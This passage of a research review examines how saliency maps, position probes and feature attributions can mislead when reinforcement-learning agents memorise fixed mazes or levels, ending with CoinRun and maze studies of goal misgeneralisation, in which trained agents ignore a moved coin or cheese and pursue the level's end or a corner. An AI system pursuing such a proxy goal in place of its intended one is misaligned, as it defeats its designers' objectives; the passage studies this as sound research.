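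In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a different type of agent, a deep Q-network, to play Amidar from a fixed start. When they filled in one line of the grid before the game began, which left the agent slightly closer to completing the level, its reward fell by an order of magnitude. In their version of the game, the enemies follow a timetable, so an agent could learn to avoid them on its usual route without responding to where they are. The result is consistent with a policy that depends on familiar images, but it does not show which part of the image the agent relied on.

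### Planted hints and hidden counts

The best evidence for saliency maps is still the hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues, in which the maps showed a difference between agents that used planted hints and control agents that played equally well. To test whether non-experts could also tell the difference, the researchers showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

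| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the main information the first agent used. The agent's performance had not revealed this shortcut. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement might have come from a second viewing.

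Several features of the experiment made this possible. The hints were in a known strip at the top of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game appeared, so saliency there had an obvious meaning. They were also in the current frame, which the method blurs. The control agents showed that the strip did not attract saliency merely because of its position or sharp edges. A landmark in a fixed maze is in the current frame too, but saliency on it has no such obvious meaning, and the experimenter would have to add a control.

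A step count in memory has no place on the screen, so blurring leaves it untouched. For a recurrent agent, the method changes only the current frame oₜ and keeps the memory hₜ₋₁ the same:

S = ½‖π(hₜ₋₁, oₜ) − π(hₜ₋₁, oₜ′)‖².

If the memory holds the step count, the same count enters both terms. It cancels out if the network simply adds the contributions of memory and image. In other networks, the count may change how strongly the agent responds to a region, but no pixel represents the count.

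Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle but hardly highlighted the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying out a precise series of actions. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

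That is plausible, and it agrees with the later finding that some recurrent Pong policies can play without using the image to choose between branches. But the agent had a memory, so it could also have tracked the ball by recording its position and speed from earlier frames. A blur in one frame would then have had little effect. Low saliency on the ball fits both explanations. This claim was one of those in Atrey and colleagues' survey that had no experiment to support them.

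Saliency methods can also be applied to memory, but the results are less informative. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory values by 1% at each step and measured how much the policy changed. It changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they cautioned that any disturbance might have its greatest effect at that moment. Nor can a reader tell from a single number per step whether the agent remembers the ball's speed or a count of steps. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, a tool that displays an agent's whole memory as a heat map over time, which an analyst can filter by the agent's movements or by the objects in view. They noted that memory is hard to interpret because it has many dimensions, which depend on the past and are correlated with one another.

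Even on the current frame, the blurring method has a weakness that matters for memorised play. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced the learned weights of four agents with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked how much the saliency maps changed. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal. Maps from the blurring method depended little on the output layer's weights, compared with maps from a similar method that covers regions with a plain patch. The output layer turns features into scores for particular actions. A method insensitive to its weights may show which features the network detects, but it is a poor guide to which action the network has learned to link with them.

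### Attention profiles

In the 2026 revision of their study, Beylier and colleagues tried to make saliency maps less dependent on interpretation. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the score, and average the result over a set of images. They call an object's share of the total "attention", though it is a summary of saliency and not a separate mechanism in the network. Their main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation. For an object o and a set of N images, it is

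h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x).

Here x runs over the images and k over the neurons in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that neuron's activity that the method traces back to the object. For example, suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and half of the first neuron's activity and a fifth of the second's come from the ball. The attention to the ball in that image is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.

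Every agent was given the same 50 images at every stage of training. The images came from 10 untrained and 10 trained agents, so they did not all come from one agent's usual route. Because the images are fixed, any change in attention must come from a change in the network's weights, not from the agent visiting different places. The approach suits networks without recurrent memory, whose response to an image does not depend on earlier ones. However, an agent that has memorised a route may respond to unfamiliar images in ways that reward never shaped.

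The profiles correctly predicted behaviour in Breakout. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while the others were largely unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This differs from the result in Amidar, but there Atrey and colleagues changed the number itself, whereas a new colour leaves the digits readable.

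Attention also matched behaviour in a custom version of Pong with two balls. Beylier and colleagues randomised the balls' initial direction to stop agents from memorising a sequence of actions. They gave 20 agents from each version of the game 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball. The agents most often went for the ball they had given more attention. Agents trained with a second ball that earned no reward still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

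In the custom Pong games, gradient and blurring methods assigned more saliency to the displayed score than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the gradient and blurring methods produce less sharply focused maps, so saliency from the paddle may spill over onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. Those methods also assigned more than 60% of the total saliency to the background. High saliency on a score or timer is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone changes that object and observes the agent's behaviour.

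### An arm that can find the buttons without sight

In the work of Beylier and colleagues, the closest parallel to a fixed maze is a button-pressing task for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The arm faces a screen and four coloured buttons. In each trial, the screen shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. The agent receives images and proprioception, which is information about the arm's own joints and muscles. Relevance propagation can measure how much proprioception contributes because it is an input. It could not do this for a step count that the network generated internally.

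The buttons never moved in the original task, and the agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. The agents needed the screen to know which colour to press, but they could learn each button's position once and then reach it by proprioception. The researchers compare this to muscle memory. It also resembles dead reckoning in a maze with a fixed layout.

To check this explanation, they trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons whose positions shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons gave significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009), a large difference of 1.31 standard deviations. Gradient maps differed in the same direction, but the result was not statistically conclusive.

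The result supports the view that agents did not need to see the buttons when the layout was fixed. But the task with moving buttons was much harder, with agents scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so some of the extra attention may reflect an unfinished search for a strategy rather than successful use of vision. Beylier and colleagues also did not test what agents trained with fixed buttons would do when the buttons moved. If those agents had kept reaching for the old positions, this would have confirmed the over-reliance on proprioception that the attention profiles suggest.

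## What does a position probe show in a fixed maze?

Like a saliency map, a position probe can mislead in a fixed maze. It can appear to recover an accurate map from a network that encodes only the number of steps taken.

### A counter on a ten-cell loop

Suppose a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, runs round the edge of a block of squares four wide and three high. An agent walks round it one cell per step, making three moves right, two up, three left and two down. If every episode begins in cell 0, then after t steps the agent is in cell t mod 10, the remainder after dividing t by 10.

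Now suppose that the agent's memory holds no information from the images. It has two activations that work like a clock hand making one turn every ten steps:

h₁ = cos(36t°), h₂ = sin(36t°).

A linear probe can give each cell k the score

cos(36k°) h₁ + sin(36k°) h₂ = cos(36(t − k)°),

which is highest when k = t mod 10. The probe therefore names the right cell at every step, and its accuracy is 100%. A plot of the two activations would even show ten points in a ring, in the same order as the cells. It would look like a map of the loop, although nothing in the network responds to the maze.

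Random starts distinguish a step counter from a representation of position. If the experimenter takes the same agent round the loop from a randomly chosen cell s, its position after t steps is (s + t) mod 10, but the probe still outputs t mod 10. It is right only when s is 0, which is 10% of the time. Training a new probe on these episodes would not help, because the step number now carries no information about the cell. With only two equally likely starting cells, the step number still predicts position with 50% accuracy.

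Random starts do not remove the information in the agent's own movements. The table gives the best accuracy a probe could reach from each kind of information, assuming no two cells look the same.

| Information | At the start | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number, fixed start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Step number, random start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
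| Past actions, random start | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Current image, random start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the agent's last move was right, it could be in any of three cells, but each sequence of three moves occurs at only one place on the loop. A memory of the last three moves is therefore enough to determine the agent's position. The agent may have used its images to choose those moves, but a probe that reads position from its memory cannot show whether it did.

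### Recognising places in the only maze

A network without memory can also produce a misleading score. If each of the loop's ten cells has its own picture on the wall, a feed-forward encoder turns the ten views into ten different lists of numbers. The probe learns which list goes with which cell and scores 100% wherever the agent starts, even if the agent doesn't represent how the cells are arranged. If someone rearranged the pictures, the probe would predict the wrong cells.

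The knowledge of places may even be in the probe rather than the agent. A linear probe can learn any labelling of ten points in a space of nine or more dimensions, unless the points all lie in a subspace of fewer than nine dimensions. An encoder with random weights and a few hundred outputs would usually map ten distinct views to points that meet this condition, so an untrained network could also score 100%.

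Mirowski and colleagues trained and tested their position probes in the same maze where each agent had learned, so this explanation could apply to their results. The starting position varied in all five of their mazes. Two mazes were static, and in two "random goal" mazes the goal and fruit moved at the start of each episode. In the fifth maze, which was I-shaped, the goal moved among four arms between episodes. The table shows the probe's accuracy for the best-scoring agent of each type in four of these mazes.

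| Maze | Squares | Images, no memory | Images and memory | Images, memory, velocity and past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small static | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Small random goal | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large random goal | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-maze | 77 | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

The agents in the last column also received their previous reward and learned to predict depth as a side task.

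The memoryless agent's 64.3% in the small static maze must have come from the current image. Mirowski and colleagues took this as a sign that the encoder memorises position in its weights. In the large static maze, which has 135 squares, the same type of agent reached 55.6%. The memoryless agent also played fairly well in the small static maze, averaging 83% of a human expert's score. The researchers suggest that it had learned either to react to each view or to follow walls.

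The time taken to find the goal also suggests that agents stored much of what they knew in their weights. In the small static maze, the best agent took 5.9 seconds to first reach the goal in an episode and 5.4 seconds on later visits, so it had little left to learn about where the goal was. In the small maze with a moving goal, the same type of agent took 14.0 seconds the first time and 7.1 seconds afterwards, so it did learn during the episode.

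A step counter probably does not explain the recurrent agents' scores, because their starts were random. Mirowski and colleagues also found that the probe's estimates became uncertain whenever the agent reappeared somewhere new, then grew more certain with further observations, which a counter would not cause. However, the agents that received velocity and past actions could have combined images with dead reckoning, and the accuracy figures do not show how much each contributed.

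The plain recurrent agent is easier to interpret because it received only images. The probe was 24 percentage points more accurate for this agent than for the memoryless agent in the small static maze, but no more accurate in the small maze with a moving goal. This may be because routes from different starts soon merge when the goal is fixed, which makes the recent past a better guide to position. Both agents may instead have learned less in the moving-goal maze, where they scored 64 and 66 points, compared with 91 for the agent with extra inputs.

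An apparent code for position may partly encode the agent's next few actions. When the researchers plotted the I-maze agents' memories in two dimensions, the plain recurrent agent's memories formed four distinct clusters, one for each goal location. A more elaborate agent's memories formed only two main clusters, each combining diagonally opposite arms of the maze, which require the same sequence of turns.

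### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A decodable map is evidence of sight only if agents without sight lack one. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained blind recurrent agents to reach a given point in computer models of real buildings. The agents received the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading relative to the start, and their previous action, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall. They trained in 483 scenes with random starts. In 18 new scenes, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes.

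The agents' position relative to the start was one of their inputs, so decoding it would have revealed little. Wijmans and colleagues instead decoded information the agents had to work out, such as whether the last action had caused a collision. A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted this with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96%. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual.

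The researchers also trained a larger decoder to draw a floor plan of the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area that both marked as free by the area that at least one marked as free. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for a network with random weights that the researchers moved along the same paths. The test scenes were new to both the agent and the decoder, so neither could have memorised them.

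These floor plans were rough, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the decoder's general knowledge of how buildings are laid out as well as the agent's memory. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, for example, the decoder often drew another wall parallel to it. The comparison with the untrained network is therefore more informative than the 32.5% itself.

Decoding a floor plan does not show that the agent uses it, so the researchers also tested what happened when they limited the agent's memory. With only its latest observation in memory, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. These agents had trained without a memory limit, so the unfamiliar restriction could itself have harmed their performance. The researchers therefore also trained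 agents with fixed limits of up to 256 steps. Longer memories generally helped these agents too, but even those with 256 steps did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

In another experiment, they copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which had trained to use such memories and then had to make the same journey. The second agent's paths were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This gain overstates the value of the memory, because the researchers left out journeys that the first agent had failed to complete. The same exclusion applied to second agents that began with an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and both were 13 percentage points less efficient than those given a trained agent's memory.

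The copied memory held more than a recording of the route. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had never visited, and the memory helped it just as much when it travelled from the goal back to the start. With its position sensor switched off, it could still complete many journeys of up to 5 metres using only the copied memory and its previous actions. This is evidence that the memory held usable spatial information, which the agents had acquired without seeing anything.

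When Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in one building at a time, with coordinates that stayed the same between episodes, the agents learned a different strategy. They memorised the shortest paths and followed them with 99% efficiency, but they could not find their way in a new building. The agents could get their exact location from the coordinates, so they did not need to explore or build a map during the episode. The experiment changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it does not separate their effects.

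The researchers also tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera. An untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained agent on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained agent scored higher on a measure that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). The evidence for a map was therefore stronger in the study's blind agents. An agent with a camera may have less need to store a detailed map, since it can look again.

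### Decoding position in foraging arenas

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied recurrent agents that had to find food and water while avoiding predators. Each arena was a grid of 96 × 96 squares, and the agent saw only the 9 × 11 squares around it. A program generated a new layout for every episode but always started the agent in the centre. Linear probes estimated, from the agent's memory at a given moment, the distance and direction between its position then and its position at an earlier or later time. The probes did better than a baseline of average displacement up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The researchers interpret this as memory and planning that emerged without an explicit model of the world.

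The varied layouts rule out an encoder that has memorised particular places, especially since one probe worked across many arenas. The encoder is also unlikely to be just counting steps, because the probes were trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the last 25%, where the step numbers were all new. But the agent always began in the centre, so its displacement from the start was the same as its position in the arena. The results therefore cannot show whether the agent recognised its place in the arena or only tracked its movements.

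A more serious problem for the claim that position coding emerged is that the researchers had trained the agents to predict their own position relative to the start. When they removed this objective, the probes did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced a position code that the probes could read. Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also report that agents without the objective did worse in large arenas, so it probably helped agents to know their position.

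The predictions about the future are also weaker evidence of planning than they seem, because an agent's current position can predict its later movements without any plan. An agent near the eastern edge of a bounded arena is more likely to move west than east. Suppose that positions along one axis have variance σ² throughout, and that the correlation between positions k steps apart is ρ. The displacement over k steps then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). After a linear prediction from the current position, the remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), so the fraction left unexplained is

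σ²(1 − ρ²) / 2σ²(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2.

If ρ is 0.5, the agent's current position explains a quarter of the variance in both later and past displacement. Average displacement is therefore too easy a baseline to beat, and a probe that receives only the current position would be a fairer comparison.

### Hidden automata and random play

An agent's behaviour can make a probe's task easier by keeping the agent in a few familiar situations. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured this effect with hidden automata instead of mazes. An automaton has a small set of states and a rule for moving between them each time a symbol appears. The agent sees the symbols but has to work out the state, much as a maze agent works out its position. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks the others at random. The agent earns a reward if the automaton finishes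 in one of certain states.

Allchin scored each probe by its recovery:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority).

Here, majority is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If one state accounts for 60% of the steps and the probe is right 80% of the time, its recovery is 0.5. Allchin counted an automaton's state as learned if the average recovery over five training runs was at least 0.5.

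The study covered 153 randomly generated automata. When the probes used data from the agents' own play, 47 automata passed. Allchin then fed sequences of random symbols to the same trained networks and fitted new probes to their activations. Ten of the 47 now failed, and four that had failed now passed. About a fifth of the original passes had therefore depended on the narrower data. The agents' own play already covered at least 93% of the states, so the correction could be much larger for an agent that follows a single route through a maze.

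High reward without a recoverable state was rare in this study. Among the 106 automata that failed the original test, agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two. But the random symbols made a memorised sequence of actions unreliable, so this result does little to weaken the worry about memorised routes in a deterministic maze with a fixed start, where the same actions always lead to the same place.

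### Controls for a position probe

The most direct control for a step counter is a probe that receives only the step number. If it predicts position as well as the probe of the agent's memory does, a counter in the memory would be enough to explain the result. A second control probe should receive the agent's past actions and any velocity or collision signals the agent had. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, past actions determine position, so no probe of the memory could do better. This comparison is therefore informative only with random starts, and mainly in the first few steps. On the ten-cell loop, seeing the image can add 90 percentage points to the accuracy at the start, 60 after one move and 20 after two, but nothing after that.

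Hewitt and Liang's control, which trains the probe on random labels, does not reveal when a network is only counting steps. Suppose an experimenter gives each step number from 0 to 99 a random label from 0 to 9 and uses the same labels in every episode. The clock-hand memory repeats every ten steps, so it cannot distinguish step 3 from step 13, and a probe trained on it would score below 30% on average. A probe for the true cells would still score 100% from a fixed start. The experimenter might take this large difference as evidence that the network encodes position, when it has only a clock. Renumbering the cells does not work as a control either, because a linear probe learns separate weights for each cell and would score exactly as before.

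A probe's training and test data must also be carefully separated. Allchin kept whole episodes together so that neighbouring steps could not end up on both sides. In a fixed maze with a fixed start, however, a settled agent repeats the same episode, so the test set is a copy of the training set. A stricter test splits the episodes by starting cell. A probe of the counter trained on episodes that begin in cells 0 to 4 of the loop can reach 20% accuracy by guessing one of the five possible cells, but the same guesses are always wrong on episodes that begin in cells 5 to 9. An encoder that recognises the ten views would pass this test but fail on a held-out layout with the pictures rearranged.

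Testing a probe on new layouts requires a target that means the same thing in each one, such as the free space around the agent's path in the study by Wijmans and colleagues. The interpretation also depends on what the agent can already see. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a coarse map from a language model navigating a grid. The prompt contained the whole grid, so the map is evidence that the model encoded the layout it was given, but not that it built a map from partial views.

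None of these controls shows that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. To test this, an experimenter can change the decoded quantity inside the network and check whether the action changes to match. Allchin did this with agents that had to make a sequence of symbols end in 101. The probes decoded the state well, although the agents controlled it poorly. In five training runs, editing the memory towards a different state produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction. In two of the runs, the targeted edits did no better than the random ones, so they gave no sign that the agent was using the state the probe had found.

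A successful edit would still not distinguish a position code from a step counter. If an experimenter turned the clock hand in the ten-cell example forward by 108°, the agent would act as though it were three cells further on, whether it chose its moves by using the two activations as a clock or as a map. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to vary the starting position and check whether the activations follow the agent's position or the number of steps it has taken.

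## Does training on varied layouts make an agent's features trustworthy?

An agent trained in one maze can earn full reward by counting steps or by recognising the few views it sees. The obvious remedy is to train it on so many layouts that neither strategy is practical. Recognising walls, enemies and goals wherever they appear then helps the agent earn reward, so a feature in its network that seems to detect one of them is more likely to do so. Much of the evidence for and against this idea comes from the video game CoinRun.

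### The game and the agent

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on very many of them. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* justifies this design by comparing testing an agent on its training levels to testing a classifier on its training set. It also notes that agents had already overfitted in Sonic the Hedgehog and had memorised a large number of layouts in generated mazes. CoinRun imitates the style of Sonic but is easy enough for existing methods to learn.

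In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers published a study of a CoinRun agent. The agent's feed-forward network received one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time. Two small squares in the corner showed the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so it could infer its motion from a single frame. After about 2 billion steps of training, it failed about one level in 200. Because the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is in effect its estimated probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time needed to finish.

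### From activations to named features

To find which objects raised or lowered the value estimate, the 2020 team analysed a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Let A(x) be that layer's activations for an image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value is V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by the gradient of F at that point. However, the gradient can be zero once an activation has had its full effect. Suppose that F(a) = min(a, 1) and a = 2. A small change in a doesn't change F, so the method assigns a zero attribution, although setting a to 0 would reduce F from 1 to 0.

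The team used integrated gradients, which avoid this problem by averaging the gradient while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to F(a) − F(0), so the method divides all of the value estimate above the baseline F(0) among the activations.

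The team reduced the layer's 32 channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, which here groups channels whose attributions rise and fall together. To name each feature, they looked at the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. The patches showed coins for one feature, buzzsaws for another and enemies moving left for another. Coins usually counted towards finishing the level and hazards against it.

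They then tested two of the hazard features by editing the network. For each feature, they changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the component of the activations along that feature's direction. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and had no measurable effect on other failures. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised the losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

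These edits are good evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on the two features. But the network must also have had other ways of detecting a buzzsaw, because the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the team made them invisible in the game. The team did not edit the coin feature.

### The diversity hypothesis

Only the third of the five convolutional layers had features the team could readily interpret. It located objects, and their arrangement is what CoinRun's level generator varies. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour combinations, which are enough for a game with few visual patterns. Later layers seemed to mix several objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

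This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network will usually develop features people can interpret, at whatever level of abstraction, if and only if its training data vary enough at the same level. They argued for "only if" on the grounds that people can make sense of a feature only if it is fairly general, and training does not push a network to learn general features when memorised ones earn the same reward. They were less sure of the "if" part, because variety cannot guarantee an interpretable feature unless the feature is also relevant to the task, but they expected it to hold very often in practice.

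To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers independently judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each set size, the table averages the two agents' success rates and the four ratings.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
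|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8%–52.5% |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3%–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0%–21.3% |
| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8%–45.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8%–90.0% |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0%–90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0%–96.3% |

Success on the training levels was nearly perfect regardless of how many levels were used, so it does not distinguish the agents. Success on new levels and the interpretability of the features both rose with the number of training levels, but not always together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels improved by 11 percentage points while the features became no easier to interpret. At 3,000 levels, the agents completed nine in ten new levels, but the researchers could make sense of only about a third of the features.

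### An agent with 100 levels

The agents trained on 100 levels are this experiment's closest parallel to an agent in a fixed maze. The team displayed the value estimate of one of them, which rose smoothly from the beginning of a level to the end, suggesting that the agent had memorised how much time was left. With the team's discount of γ = 0.999, an agent that is certain to reach the coin in k steps should estimate a value proportional to 0.999ᵏ. This factor rises smoothly, from 0.74 with 300 steps to go to 0.90 with 100 to go. An agent in an unfamiliar level cannot be so certain, so its estimate should fall when a hazard appears and recover once the hazard is past.

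The network had no memory, so it must have worked out the remaining time from the current image. Attributions indicated that it used irrelevant objects in the background, since the features that raised or lowered the value estimate fell on them. This is an image-lookup strategy, like relying on the timer in Sonic, although the evidence covers only the value estimate, not the choice of actions.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

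The team listed several flaws in the experiment. The raters did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value curve. The team also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as still "highly unproven".

The disagreement between raters supports this caution. One researcher judged 52.5% of a 100-level agent's features to be interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75% to be. Even if their ratings had agreed, they would not show a causal link between generalisation and interpretability, because the number of levels could affect each separately.

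Another of the team's experiments did not fit the hypothesis. To find out what individual neurons responded to, they optimised an image to excite each one, a method that works well for image classifiers. For the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour. They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, and separately tried adding noise to the images, but the clouds remained. They attributed this to CoinRun requiring little visual skill, so that a network can still get by with small telltale groups of pixels. Variety may therefore have to be judged by what the task demands as well as by how different the images look.

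The rating criteria have another weakness. A feature that responds to coins and raises the value estimate would count as interpretable, because the agent earns reward for coins. But the coin was at the far right of every level, however much the rest varied, so the feature would get the same rating whether the network treated the coin as the goal or as one more sign that the level was nearly over. Later work on CoinRun has mainly used behaviour to test which of these is true, and has not repeated the ratings.

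### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still avoided hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes collecting the coin by running into it on the way. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, is now usually called goal misgeneralisation.

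Accidental collisions with the coin can make the result look less severe than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude comparison policy, which chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was often aiming for the coin. Its small advantage could come entirely from its skill at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper was written to promote its authors' proprietary alternative, but this result agrees with the original finding.

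Koch and colleagues later also examined their agent's value estimate, comparing 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

### Do the two coin findings conflict?

The 2020 team had read their coin feature as one that raised the value estimate. Koch and colleagues found that coins did not affect theirs. The two studies differed in several ways:

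| | The 2020 team | Koch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game version | Original CoinRun, with speed shown in the corner | Procgen version, without the speed display |
| Network | Five convolutional layers, no memory | Deeper network with skip connections, no memory |
| Training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |
| Attribution | Integrated gradients from a hidden layer | Plain gradients from the pixels |
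| Coin in the tests | Always at the end of the level | Present or absent at different stages |

The networks may have learned different things. The 2020 team reported one example suggesting that coins did affect their network. For a single frame, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network falsely detected a coin in a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background. But the shape was next to a wall, so the example does not separate the effect of a coin from that of its usual surroundings.

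The 2020 team never reported moving the coin, but they recognised the ambiguity created by having both coins and long walls at the end of every level. They pointed out that if the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 works equally well in training, including 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall, which would fit what Koch and colleagues found.

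The different methods could also give different answers for the same network. Integrated gradients divide up the output along a path on which every activation is only partly present, and no real game image lies on that path. For example, let c and w be the strengths of a coin feature and a wall feature, each 0 or 1 in real images, and let the value be

F(c, w) = min(1, w(1 + c)).

The value is 1 if the wall is present and 0 if it is absent, with or without the coin. But when integrated gradients raise both features together from 0 to 1, the coin has some influence until the value reaches its maximum, at α ≈ 0.62. The coin therefore receives an attribution of about 0.19, and the wall receives 0.81. A positive attribution to the coin thus doesn't show that the coin makes a difference in any real image.

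The most direct comparison applied the 2020 team's own tools to levels with moved coins. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), jbkjr and Langosco, two members of the group that had moved the coin, reported that the coin generally lost its positive attribution once it was away from its usual place. A single feature had previously seemed to detect coins, but now several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The two researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to coins in some way, but its response seemed to depend on the context.

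In reply, one of the researchers from the 2020 team pointed out that the network had learned from the original version of the game, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, so more than the coin's position had changed. The analysis had also used the altered levels to select which features to display, which might have excluded a coin feature with a weaker effect. A lower attribution could mean either that the feature responded less to a moved coin or that the value estimate relied on it less. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

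Finding a coin feature when every coin stands beside the final wall does not show that the feature detects coins in general, or prove that the agent wants coins. The evidence does not, however, establish a contradiction.

### A wall the agent could walk through

The agent may have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than the coin. Koch and colleagues found that gradient maps of the value estimate suggested this, highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin. They cautioned that the maps could not rule out that the coin also mattered somewhat. They also ignored the sign of the gradients, because buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value.

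To separate the effect of the wall from that of moving right, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. The value estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent kept moving right, whereas an agent that acted to keep this estimate high should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to move right, that the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall, and that neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin.

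This matters for interpretation because the two outputs shared most of one network. The value estimate helps train the policy, but it does not choose the actions after training. A map or feature that correctly explains the value estimate can therefore mislead readers about what the agent does. The coin feature from 2020 came from value attributions, so even if its meaning had been certain, it would not have shown that the agent steered towards coins.

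### Mazes with the goal in one corner

Koch and colleagues trained an agent on generated mazes where the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

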